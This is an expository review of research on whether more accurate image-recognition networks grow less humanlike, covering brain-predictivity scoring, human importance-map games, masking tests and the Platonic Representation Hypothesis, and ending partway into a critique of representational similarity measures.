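# Whether more accurate vision models become less humanlike in their representations

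## How the humanlikeness of a vision model is measured

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image and returns information about it, most often the name of the main object. The leading vision models are deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of photographs. Engineers build them to recognise things. Neuroscientists and psychologists also use them as working theories of how people and monkeys see, because for some years the networks that recognised objects best also matched brain recordings best in their internal activity.

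Researchers disagree about whether more accurate models still match biological vision more closely. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the match has stopped improving with accuracy and in some cases has begun to worsen. By contrast, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that more accurate models had internal activity more similar to one another's, and that the models most similar to one another also matched human brain scans best.

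Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A network might count as humanlike if its activity resembles a brain's, or if it relies on the same parts of a picture, treats the same objects as similar, or gets the same pictures wrong as people do. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) compared 80 models on 69 measures and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198, with some pairs correlating negatively. More accurate models also don't necessarily make humanlike errors. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on naming objects from filled silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the human observers, only four shared people's errors as closely as people share one another's.

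### Networks, layers and ImageNet accuracy

A deep network is a calculation arranged in layers. The image enters as a grid of numbers, with one set for each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies some of those numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it. In a network built for classification, the last layer has one unit per category, and the unit with the highest output gives the answer. Researchers train the network by showing it labelled photographs and repeatedly adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce the error, but they don't specify what the layers in between should compute.

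The vision models in this literature are often convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A vision transformer, the newer design, divides the image into patches and computes how much each patch should use information from the others.

A layer's representation of an image is the pattern of activity it produces for that image. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of work, has 4,096 units in the layer just before its category scores, so that layer represents a photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers. Likewise, a brain region's representation of a photograph is the pattern of firing across its neurons.

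These studies usually measure recognition skill by ImageNet accuracy, the share of test photographs that a model assigns to the correct category out of 1,000. AlexNet scores about 58%, and the best network in the 2018 comparison described below scored 82.9%. These scores understate what models can do, because the standard test accepts only one label per photograph and many photographs show objects from several of the categories, such as a desk with a screen, a keyboard and a mug. In one test image, the official label is "picket fence", though the fence is behind a wedding party.

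Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, dealt with this by relabelling 20,000 of the 50,000 validation images and a similar number from a newer test set, and accepting every correct label. About a fifth of the images had more than one correct label. This scoring raised the models' accuracy by a median of 8.9 percentage points but changed their ranking little.

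The same project also measured human accuracy. Five people labelled 1,000 of the ImageNet images and scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, while the best model of early 2020 scored 95.5%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported an older, often-quoted human error rate of 5.1%, which came from a single annotator who had five guesses per image. The newer range is more reliable, but the labellers worked under unusual conditions. All five helped write the study, and they had trained for two months. They could consult a written guide and 100 example photographs per category, and they took a median of 26 seconds per image. They had the most difficulty with animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best labeller scored above 99%, compared with 95% for the best model.

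Models have since matched people's overall accuracy. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reported that the best models scored above 97% on the multi-label test, and that expert reviewers judged nearly half of the remaining "mistakes" to be correct answers. When a weak model corrects an error, it usually becomes more humanlike, but a model already at human level has fewer errors left on images that people get right, and some of its further gains must come from images that people get wrong.

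### Brain predictivity, step by step

Most brain comparisons concern the ventral visual pathway, a chain of areas that carries information about what an object is. It starts with V1 at the back of the brain, where neurons respond to edges, and runs through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. IT neurons respond similarly to an object despite changes in its position, size, pose and background. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, trained simple classifiers on recordings from macaque monkeys and found that IT activity supported human-level recognition however much the view of the object varied, while V4 activity did so only when the variation was small. Researchers who study recognition therefore treat IT as the main target. They rely on macaques because the recordings require implanted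 electrodes and the macaque pathway has close counterparts in the human brain.

Brain predictivity is the standard score for how well a network matches such recordings. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks vision models by brain predictivity and by agreement with primate behaviour. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) describes the benchmark's version of brain predictivity as follows.

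Two macaques looked at 2,560 grey-scale images, each showing an object from one of eight categories pasted onto a natural background at a random position, size and angle. Each image appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4. A site's response to an image is its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

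The researchers then ran the same images through a network and stored the activity of several of its layers. They could not tell in advance which layer should correspond to IT, so they carried out the remaining steps for each layer and kept the best result.

Next, the researchers fitted a readout for each recording site, a weighted sum of the network's units that came as close as possible to the site's responses on a training portion of the images. They fitted only these weights to brain data and left the network unchanged. They used a linear mapping because a more flexible one could do much of the visual processing itself and make almost any network look brainlike. Even a linear fit has more weights than the data can determine, so Schrimpf and colleagues first compressed each layer to 1,000 dimensions and used a form of regression with 25 components.

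Finally, they used the fitted weights to predict responses to images left out of the fit, and computed the correlation *r* between the predicted and recorded responses at each site. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the recordings.

No model can reach 1, because neurons do not respond identically each time the same picture appears. The highest score any model could reach, given that variation, is the noise ceiling. Suppose a site's true responses vary across images with variance *s*², a single presentation adds noise with variance *e*², and the experimenters average *n* presentations. The ceiling on the correlation is then

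*c* = √( *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²/*n*) )

If the noise variance is ten times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.30 for one presentation and 0.91 for the average of 47, which explains why experimenters repeat each image so often. The true values of *s*² and *e*² are unknown, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the repeats. They split the presentations of each image into two random halves, average within each half and correlate the two sets of averages. With *h* for that correlation, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the estimate as

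*c* = √( 2*h* / (1 + *h*) )

where the fraction corrects for the fact that each half contains only half the data. The full score for *m* recording sites is the average of correlation over ceiling:

brain predictivity = (1/*m*) × Σ (*rᵢ* / *cᵢ*)

For example, if the two halves of a single site's data correlate at 0.68, the ceiling is 0.90. A network that predicts the site's responses to new images with a correlation of 0.45 scores 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50, or half of what a perfect model could achieve.

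Published scores do not all follow this formula. Yamins and colleagues squared the correlation before correcting for noise, which gives a share of explainable variance; on that scale the site above scores 25%. The 2018 Brain-Score numbers are plain correlations, with the ceiling given alongside. Maier and colleagues note that researchers often leave out the square root and treat the split-half reliability itself (0.81 in the example) as the highest possible correlation, which raises the site's score to 0.56. The IT ceiling of 0.817 in the 2018 paper appears, from its description, to be a reliability of this kind. The best network's correlation with IT was 0.606, which is 74% of 0.817 but 67% of its square root.

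When models are compared against the same ceiling on a single set of recordings, an error in that ceiling hardly alters their order or the direction of a trend with accuracy. It does alter how much room for improvement seems to remain, and it makes comparisons between datasets unreliable. Maier and colleagues found that common estimators put the ceiling too low in various settings, which makes models look closer to perfect than they are. Schrimpf and colleagues point out that a ceiling based on repeats within one animal may instead be too high, since no single model can be expected to reproduce each monkey's quirks, and two monkeys are too few to estimate how large those quirks are.

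Current studies use the same general method but change the details. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used 22,248 object images and recordings from two macaques, keeping only the IT sites with reasonably repeatable responses (157 in one animal and 141 in the other). It fitted the readout from 50 summary dimensions per model instead of a full layer. The median ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83. With human brain scans, the linear readout may be too lenient to rank the leading models. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the best models' agreement with human brains matched or exceeded the agreement between two people's brains in almost every visual region.

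### Measures of behaviour

Three other measures compare models with human behavior rather than brain activity. Feature agreement is the correlation between the image regions that people mark as important for recognition and those that most affect a model's decision. Odd-one-out accuracy is how often people choose the same odd image out of three as the one identified from a model's representation. Error consistency is how much two observers agree on which images they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement expected from their accuracies alone. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it for comparing networks with people.

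Brain-Score includes a behavioural test of whether a model has trouble with the same images, and confuses the same pairs of objects, as people who see each picture for a tenth of a second. People make mistakes under those conditions, so a model with perfect accuracy could not get a perfect score. Schrimpf and colleagues compared the most accurate network in their set with human observers. It did clearly worse than people on about 35% of the cases and clearly better on about 4%, so better recognition would still have closed most of the remaining gap at that stage.

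### The correlation of 2014 to 2018

The expectation that accuracy and brainlikeness rise together goes back to two studies from one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yamins and colleagues generated thousands of small convolutional networks and measured each one's accuracy on an eight-way object task and its fit to 168 recording sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The two measures correlated at 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings. The correlation was 0.78 among 2,043 networks that an automatic search had optimised for accuracy, although the search had used no brain data. The most accurate of these optimised networks fitted IT as closely as networks selected for that fit, but the networks selected for fit were less accurate.

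They then built a larger network for accuracy alone. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model, and its middle layers gave the best match to V4. As a control, they tested a hypothetical observer that knew every object's category and nothing else about the image. It predicted IT significantly less well than the network did, so accuracy explained only part of the match, and the layered architecture also contributed.

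*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) extended the comparison to networks that other groups had built purely for engineering. AlexNet and a 2013 successor were more accurate on the test images than the network of Yamins and colleagues, and they also predicted IT better, about as well as recordings from V4 did. Older models inspired by biology barely rose above chance on the recognition task. None of the networks accounted for all the explainable variance in IT, but the results suggested that if engineers kept improving recognition, neuroscience would get better models of the brain without separate effort.

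By 2018 there were enough strong networks to check. Schrimpf and colleagues scored dozens of them on V4, IT and behaviour, and averaged the three into an overall Brain-Score. Among models below 70% ImageNet accuracy, accuracy and Brain-Score correlated at 0.92. Above 70% they found no significant correlation. For IT alone the figure was 0.80 across all models. (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, cite 0.92 as the correlation with IT prediction, but in the 2018 paper it belongs to the composite score.)

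Individual networks show how flat the relation had become at the top:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | IT correlation | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small in-house network | 47.6% | 0.592 | 0.256 |
| AlexNet | 57.7% | 0.589 | 0.245 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9% | 0.606 | 0.378 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 0.585 | 0.389 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 0.590 | 0.351 |

PNASNet, the most accurate network in the set, predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex no better than a small network with a little over half its accuracy. Prediction of behaviour kept improving with accuracy up to a higher level, but it also declined among the most accurate networks.

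The 0.92 correlation and the lack of correlation above 70% are both less firm than they look. Many of the models behind the 0.92 were small networks that the researchers built themselves and scored at various stages of training, so part of the correlation reflects the difference between partly trained and fully trained networks. The lack of correlation above 70% rests on about eighteen published networks within a span of 13 percentage points, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues could not yet tell whether the models had really stopped becoming more brainlike or whether two monkeys and 2,560 images provided too little data to show further improvement.

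## The case that accuracy now drives models away from human vision

The argument that greater accuracy now makes vision models less humanlike comes mainly from Thomas Serre's laboratory at Brown University. Serre, Drew Linsley, Thomas Fel and their co-authors made it in studies from 2022, 2023 and 2025. They accept that networks once became more similar to primate vision as their recognition improved, but argue that this trend reversed as networks approached human accuracy.

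Three kinds of evidence support the claim that more accurate networks are becoming less humanlike. As accuracy rises, networks' decisions depend less on the image regions that people find informative. Networks also differ more from people in how their accuracy grows as an object is gradually uncovered, and they predict neural recordings from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex less well. These results come from game players, volunteers in a timed experiment and monkeys, so a flaw in one dataset would not explain them all.

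### How two games produced human importance maps

To compare the image regions that people and networks use, the laboratory first recorded which regions people use, through two online games. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, describe Clicktionary, a game for two people. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph, while the other, the student, sees a blank canvas and has to name the object. Once the teacher clicks on the photograph, small square patches keep appearing under the cursor, each showing the student that part of the photograph, until the student types the right name. Each patch must lie close to the one before, which keeps teachers from scattering them across the picture.

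Pairs scored higher when they used fewer patches, so teachers had a reason to start with the most informative part of the image. A pixel's importance is the average number of patches that pairs placed on it. Players agreed closely, with importance maps from two random halves of the players correlating at 0.88 in an experiment with 46 people and at 0.79 in one with 14 people and harder categories.

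Clicktionary needed two people online at once, which limited it to a few hundred images. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees an image with its category name above it and paints the parts most informative for recognising the object. The network tries to identify the object from those parts within seven seconds. It failed in 47% of rounds, but the researchers kept those maps too. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet images, an average of about 2.4 per image. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes, and favoured the fronts of vehicles and parts such as wheels and cockpits.

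ClickMe maps correlated strongly with Clicktionary maps of the same images, which came from human pairs. This suggests that ClickMe players marked what helps people rather than what helps only the network. The researchers also asked 120 people to decide within 550 milliseconds whether partly hidden images showed animals. Half of them saw the parts that ClickMe players had marked, and they reached their best accuracy with 40% of the marked features visible, or 6% of the image's pixels. The other half saw the parts that draw people's attention when they look at a picture without a task, and they reached their best accuracy only with the whole image.

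The maps therefore show parts that are enough for people to recognise an object, but they are weaker evidence about what people ignore. A player asked to mark the most informative parts has little reason to paint the grass around a hare, even if the grass helps people recognise the hare faster.

### From gradients to feature agreement

The network's counterpart to a human importance map is an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the network's decision. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used one of the oldest kinds, the gradient map. If *f*(*x*) is the network's score for a category on image *x*, the map's value at pixel *i* is

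*Mᵢ* = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*xᵢ*

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly. Fel and colleagues chose gradients because they are quick to compute, work the same way for every network, and have no settings to adjust.

For each image they then computed Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the network's map *M* and the human map *H*. This correlation is high when the two maps put the pixels in a similar order of importance. They averaged over *N* images and divided by 0.66, the average correlation between maps from two random halves of the players:

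feature agreement = (1/*N*) × Σ ρ(*Mₙ*, *Hₙ*) / 0.66

A score of 100% therefore means that a network agrees with a group of players as well as another group of players does. As with some published brain scores, the divisor is a split-half reliability rather than a noise ceiling. The formula used for brain recordings would convert the reliability of 0.66 into a ceiling of about 0.89 and lower every score by about a quarter. Because the divisor is the same for every network, it doesn't affect their order or the trend with accuracy.

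### The trade-off across 84 networks

Fel and colleagues applied this measure to 84 networks. Most were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone. The rest included vision transformers, networks trained on additional data and networks trained to withstand noise or deliberately misleading images. DenseNet121, a convolutional network, had 38% feature agreement, the highest among networks with ordinary training. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, feature agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the set at 85.8% on ImageNet, had only 22% feature agreement. BagNet33, which classifies images from small local patches, had the same agreement with 63% accuracy.

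Photographers usually place the main object near the middle of the picture, so a map that favoured the centre would already agree with people to some degree. To measure this effect, the researchers averaged the ClickMe maps into a single map and used it to predict the human map of each image. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this average map, which is the same for every image. The other 42 may depend on different regions from people, or their gradient maps may be too noisy to show which regions they depend on.

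The Clicktionary maps, which cover a separate set of 200 images, showed a similar trade-off. They are fewer but more reliable than the ClickMe maps, so noise in the ClickMe data is unlikely to have produced the trend.

Fel and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a Pareto front, the set of models for which no other model is better on both accuracy and agreement. A Pareto front always slopes downwards, because a model that was both less accurate and less humanlike than another would not be on it. The slope alone is therefore not evidence that the two goals conflict. The size of the fall is more telling, as the most accurate network's agreement score was little more than half the highest.

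### Recognising partly hidden objects

Because two observers can find the same parts of an image important and still use them differently, Fel and colleagues also tested 199 people on 200 grey-scale images, half of them showing animals. They hid each image behind scrambled noise and uncovered between 1% and 100% of its important pixels, starting with those that Clicktionary players had marked most. Participants saw each image once, at one level of masking, and had 550 milliseconds to decide whether it showed an animal. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers counted a network's answer as "animal" if its top category was an animal.

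They divided each observer's accuracy on the partly revealed images by its accuracy on the intact ones, then compared how quickly this relative accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. More accurate networks again tended to match people less well. BagNet33, with an accuracy of only 63%, came closest to the human curve. A standard vision transformer needed more of the important features than people did to reach the same relative accuracy.

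This experiment is valuable because it changes the network's input instead of using gradient maps. A network that depends heavily on an object's surroundings should do badly when only the parts that people find important remain. But patches of an object on scrambled noise are also unlike the photographs in a network's training set, and that alone could make it do badly.

Scores on the tests only partly agree. Across the networks with ordinary training, ClickMe scores correlated at 0.77 with Clicktionary scores and at 0.51 with masking scores. Clicktionary and masking scores correlated at only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though the Clicktionary maps determined which pixels people and networks saw in the masking test. Scores on all the tests fall as accuracy rises, but the tests may not be measuring the same property.

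### Recordings that show where neurons respond

In a 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues checked whether brain data showed the same trend. They first took the published Brain-Score results for 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings. In all three, the more accurate networks of recent years predicted the neural responses less well.

One possible explanation was that networks highly tuned to photographs handle Brain-Score's artificial grey-scale images badly. A simple classifier could distinguish the standard Brain-Score images from ImageNet photographs with 98.7% accuracy. The researchers therefore turned to recordings made with detailed colour photographs, which the same kind of classifier could hardly distinguish from ImageNet (56.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%).

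Unlike the Brain-Score data, these recordings could also be used to map which parts of a photograph excite each neuron. Two monkeys each saw 14 photographs. While the monkey looked at a fixed point, the experimenters showed each photograph in 256 positions for one animal and 49 for the other. Each neuron responds to a small area of the visual field, so a different part of the photograph fell within that area each time. The neuron's responses across all the positions form the map.

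The researchers split each network's activity into patches matching these positions, then followed the Brain-Score method, testing each fit on a held-out photograph. Noise ceilings are usually estimated from repeated presentations, but no position had any, so they used each neuron's highest correlation with another recorded neuron as its ceiling.

They tested 135 networks and found a downward-sloping Pareto front for both monkeys, and for both of the IT regions recorded in one of them. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%. In that comparison, about ten more points of accuracy brought no gain in brain predictivity, but the claim that predictivity falls depends on the wider pattern across networks. Networks trained without labels, or on images altered to fool them, were subject to the same limit. The trend also appeared in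 other time windows after the image was shown.

The response maps also suggested what the networks were getting wrong. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to some other objects and to surroundings that usually go with a face. In the large ResNet, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. The researchers also found that a standard ResNet-50's predictions depended most on the background, edges at particular angles, and a mixture of head, body, arm and hand parts. When they trained the same design to use the regions that people mark, its predictions depended most on faces, heads and arms.

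Twenty-eight photographs are a small basis for a general conclusion, and the electrodes were in parts of IT that respond especially to faces. ImageNet has no face category, so a network could improve on ImageNet without representing faces any better. Linsley and colleagues reply that the Brain-Score recordings, which did not target face regions, show the same decline. Each dataset makes up for a weakness in the other, since the Brain-Score images cover more objects and the new images are more like those the networks were trained on.

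### The turning point and the models beyond it

The 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues extends the argument to models that match or exceed human accuracy. On Brain-Score's IT data, networks predicted neural responses better as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variance, but predictions got worse as accuracy rose further. The 2018 Brain-Score comparison, which used older networks, had found no relation above 70%.

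Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score, often under a pseudonym and with little information about its training. For a more controlled comparison, the researchers took hundreds of networks from a public software library that implements them all in the same way, and tested them on the spatially mapped recordings. All had been trained on ImageNet at some stage. The researchers measured accuracy on ImageNet images relabelled by Shankar and colleagues.

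On this test, 111 networks, or 30%, were within the range of human accuracy, and four, all from the EVA family, were above it. EVA-02, from 2023, matched the IT recordings no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed for phones. The relation between accuracy and brain predictivity turned negative at TResNet, a version of ResNet adapted for fast graphics processors. The researchers found similar reversals when they measured accuracy with the original ImageNet labels or with harder image sets.

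They also repeated the ClickMe comparison with smoothed gradients. The best network, a ResNet trained on images altered to fool it, explained about half of the variance in the human maps. The researchers treat it as the turning point for feature agreement. Agreement dropped steeply among the more accurate networks. Some drop was inevitable because this network had the highest agreement, but nothing in the method required the drop to be steep.

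To find which features of a network went with a closer match, the researchers divided the networks at the turning point and ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the difference in scores each factor accounts for. The factors included the type of network, the number of layers and parameters, the input image size, and whether training had used larger collections of images or of images with text. Among the less accurate networks, higher ImageNet accuracy and more training data both went with higher brain predictivity. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design factors explained the differences. The analysis of feature agreement gave a similar result.

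Linsley and colleagues conclude that the methods that brought networks to human accuracy have nothing to do with what makes a network resemble primate vision. If they are right, more of the same engineering will not produce better models of the brain. But the result fits a plateau better than a decline. If larger networks or datasets were making models less like biological vision, size or data should have predicted lower scores among the accurate models. Neither did, although differences within such a narrow group are hard to detect. The paper's summary describes the match as levelling off and only sometimes getting worse, which is more cautious than the title of the 2023 study.

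### Cues that people do not use

The proposed explanation is that accurate networks use cues in photographs that people do not. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) give the example of a vision transformer that recognised a hare partly from the grass around it, while people marked almost only the head. The 2025 paper also lists background textures, statistics of the whole image and watermarks among these cues.

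ImageNet training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label. If hares usually appear on grass, grass is useful evidence for "hare". Larger networks trained on more data can pick up weaker patterns of this kind. On this account, networks at first become more humanlike because they are learning to recognise the parts of objects, but after that a growing share of their improvement comes from evidence that people don't need or can't easily use.

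Linsley and Serre blame this more on the training data and objective than on the networks' architecture. Their main evidence is that adding human importance maps to the training made existing architectures much more humanlike. They were replying to Bowers and colleagues, whom they describe as attributing the failures to architecture.

The explanation goes beyond what the researchers measured, which was correlations between maps, accuracy on partly hidden images, and linear fits to neurons. From these they infer that accurate networks use different cues from people, that these cues make the networks more accurate, and that the same cues weaken the match with IT. A more direct test would remove backgrounds and watermarks and check whether the most accurate networks lose more accuracy than the others. None of the three main studies reports such a test.

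In their 2022 paper, Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that networks have gone beyond human ability or that they are exploiting accidental regularities in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors. The 2025 paper acknowledges that on several behavioural tests, more accurate networks have become more like people in their decisions and even in their errors. This is some evidence against the idea that networks depend increasingly on cues foreign to people, which would be expected to make their mistakes less humanlike.

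### Whether gradient maps are a fair test

The ClickMe and Clicktionary results depend on gradient maps, which may describe some networks better than others. If the maps describe newer, more accurate networks less well, measured feature agreement could fall even if the features those networks use have not changed.

The laboratory's own 2017 Clicktionary study gives reason to take this seriously. Linsley and colleagues used several methods to make maps of a single network, VGG16. A method that traces the decision back through the layers gave a correlation of 0.33 with the human maps, while a sensitivity analysis, the family that includes gradient maps, gave 0.03. Changing the method therefore changed the correlation by 0.30 for the same network, whereas DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt differ by only about 0.11 before the division by 0.66.

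*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that gradient maps contain fine-grained noise, much of it from the steps at which convolutional networks reduce the resolution of their internal maps. To test how well a map describes a network, the researchers removed pixels from an image in the map's order of importance and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. They also did the reverse, adding pixels to a blank image, and combined the two results into one score. On a ResNet-50, plain gradients scored 0.18, the lowest of 13 methods. The best method, which hides random regions and measures the effect on the output, scored 0.41.

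Filtering out the fine detail raised the gradient score to 0.28. The best filter varied between architectures and even between ResNets of different sizes. Filtering helped vision transformers less, which suggests that their maps have different faults. Comparing unfiltered gradients across 84 networks therefore mixes differences in what the networks use with differences in how noisy their maps are.

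Fel and colleagues had checked for this in 2022 by reducing the resolution of the maps by factors of 4 and 16. The larger reduction would leave a grid of 14 by 14 for an image 224 pixels wide, yet the trade-off remained. Fine-grained noise alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the maps could still be wrong on a larger scale. The smoothed gradients in the 2025 paper also showed a decline, but the best-scoring network was now an adversarially trained ResNet. The 2022 comparison had included networks with that kind of training, but none had scored best. The decline thus seems more robust than the ranking of individual networks.

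Another check by Fel and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the trade-off. A vision transformer's attention weights can be combined across layers into a map of how much each part of the image contributes to the output. The standard transformer's attention map correlated with the human maps at 0.393, while its feature agreement from gradients was 28.7%. If the 0.393 already includes the division by 0.66, it is slightly higher than DenseNet121's 38% with gradients. If it does not, the comparable figure is about 60%. Training on human maps raised the transformer's gradient score to 72.6% but left its attention score almost unchanged, at 0.38. Fel and colleagues take this to mean that the training changed how the network used information in its decision, not where it directed its attention. Attention maps cannot simply replace gradients, because they do not show which information determines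 the decision, but the example shows that a network may look humanlike by one kind of map and not by another.

Other work raises broader doubts about attribution maps. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) found in user tests that the maps helped people detect simple biases but did little to help them understand networks in complex cases. A map can show that the head of a hare matters without showing what the network has detected there. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic images were. Several networks predicted the ratings well, and for most of these the maps remained stable when the researchers retrained the same architecture. The researchers still concluded that the maps did not identify the cues behind the human judgements.

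The best reply to these objections is that the masking experiment and the IT recordings do not use attribution maps. An error in the gradients could produce the ClickMe trend, but it could not make a network worse at recognising partly hidden animals or at predicting neurons' responses. There is therefore evidence beyond the gradient maps that accurate networks now match people and monkeys less well, though much less for the claim about which parts of the image these networks use instead.

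Independent evidence on feature agreement is still limited. Serre's laboratory designed both games, collected the maps and ran the large comparisons. Other researchers have since used ClickMe only for narrower purposes. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) could apply the measure only to networks with an output for each ImageNet category, which excluded many models trained in other ways. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) followed Fel and colleagues' procedure for a classifier built on top of an image-generating network, but had to calculate the maps differently so that gradients from the generating part would not dominate them. Neither study tests whether the decline across dozens of networks holds with other attribution methods.

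## The case that capable models converge on shared representations

Some researchers emphasise that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when the networks differ in architecture and training. If the influences that cause this convergence also shape the brain, capable networks should come to resemble it too. Serre's laboratory, by contrast, argues that networks gain accuracy partly from cues that people do not use.

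The best-known version of this idea is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that increasingly capable networks converge on one shared statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of an event and a written description of it are like two shadows of one object, so a network that learns enough from either should learn the same patterns of which things tend to occur together.

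Most of the evidence concerns whether networks come to resemble one another, not whether they are approaching an accurate model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the common endpoint would be.

### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers cannot compare two networks unit by unit, because the networks usually have different numbers of units and no unit in one has a fixed counterpart in the other. They can compare which images each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues run the same *n* images through both networks. For each image, they find the *k* other images with the closest representations in each network, then count how many of these neighbours the networks share:

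mutual nearest-neighbour score = (1/*n*) × Σ |*Aᵢ* ∩ *Bᵢ*| / *k*

Here *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are the two networks' sets of neighbours for image *i*. Suppose *k* is 3 and the first image shows a husky. One network's nearest neighbours are a wolf, a malamute and a fox, and the other's are a malamute, a wolf and a sledge. The two sets share two of three neighbours, so the husky scores 0.67. If the sets for a second image, a coffee mug, share one of three, the average score is 0.50. The order of the neighbours and their exact distances don't affect the score.

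Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 vision models, using 1,000 photographs of places and ten neighbours per photograph. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved on a varied visual benchmark and averaged the scores within each group. Models that solved more tasks represented the photographs more similarly to one another than weaker models did.

The researchers also compared vision models with language models trained only on text. Using captioned photographs from Wikipedia, they compared each photograph's neighbours in a vision model with its caption's neighbours in a language model. Agreement increased as either the vision model or the language model improved. It was higher still for CLIP, a family of vision models that learn from images paired with text. But when CLIP models were trained further on ImageNet classification, their agreement with language models fell.

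### Why capable models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards a common representation, one of which comes from the number of tasks a network must perform. Many representations are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but far fewer also support judging depth and reading signs. Each added task or training image rules out some of the remaining candidates, so networks that can do many things have fewer ways to differ.

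Greater capacity may also lead models to converge. If one representation is best for a task, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may settle on different approximations. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, even if their architectures differ. But a very large network can also fit the same data in many ways, which could lead networks to different representations. Huh and colleagues suggest that a bias towards simplicity counters this. Deep networks tend to find simple fits even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity, and the researchers suggest that this tendency strengthens with size.

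Huh and colleagues support these pressures with theory and earlier results, not with experiments that vary one pressure at a time. Because part of their argument rests on models having to solve many tasks, the hypothesis applies only to systems that do well on many tasks. They accept that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general model of reality. ImageNet classification is a single task, so a network that gains its last few points of ImageNet accuracy from backgrounds or watermarks would not count against the hypothesis. The fall in CLIP's agreement after ImageNet training fits this reading.

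For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared model would contain. The world is a series of separate events, and each image or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, its representations *f* of two observations *a* and *b* come to satisfy

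*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / ( *P*(*a*) *P*(*b*) ) ] + constant

The left side is the dot product, a measure of how similar the two representations are. The logarithm on the right, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If a beach and a surfboard each appear in 1% of observations and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as expected by chance, and the logarithm is 3.9. Since every image and every sentence stands for exactly one event, the probabilities are the same for images and sentences. A learner trained on images and a learner trained on text therefore learn the same similarities.

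Real observations do not meet the one-to-one condition, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues suggest that the missing information limits how closely two representations can agree. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions increased agreement between language and vision models.

Huh and colleagues concede other limits. Robotics has not shown the same convergence as vision and language. Engineers often try to make AI humanlike and work with similar hardware, so some of the convergence may reflect their shared habits rather than the structure of the world. Agreement between vision and language models rises with capability but reaches only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

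### How large networks can look alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raised the main objection to this evidence. Widely used similarity scores rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common. Capable networks are usually large, so a rising score may reflect their size alone.

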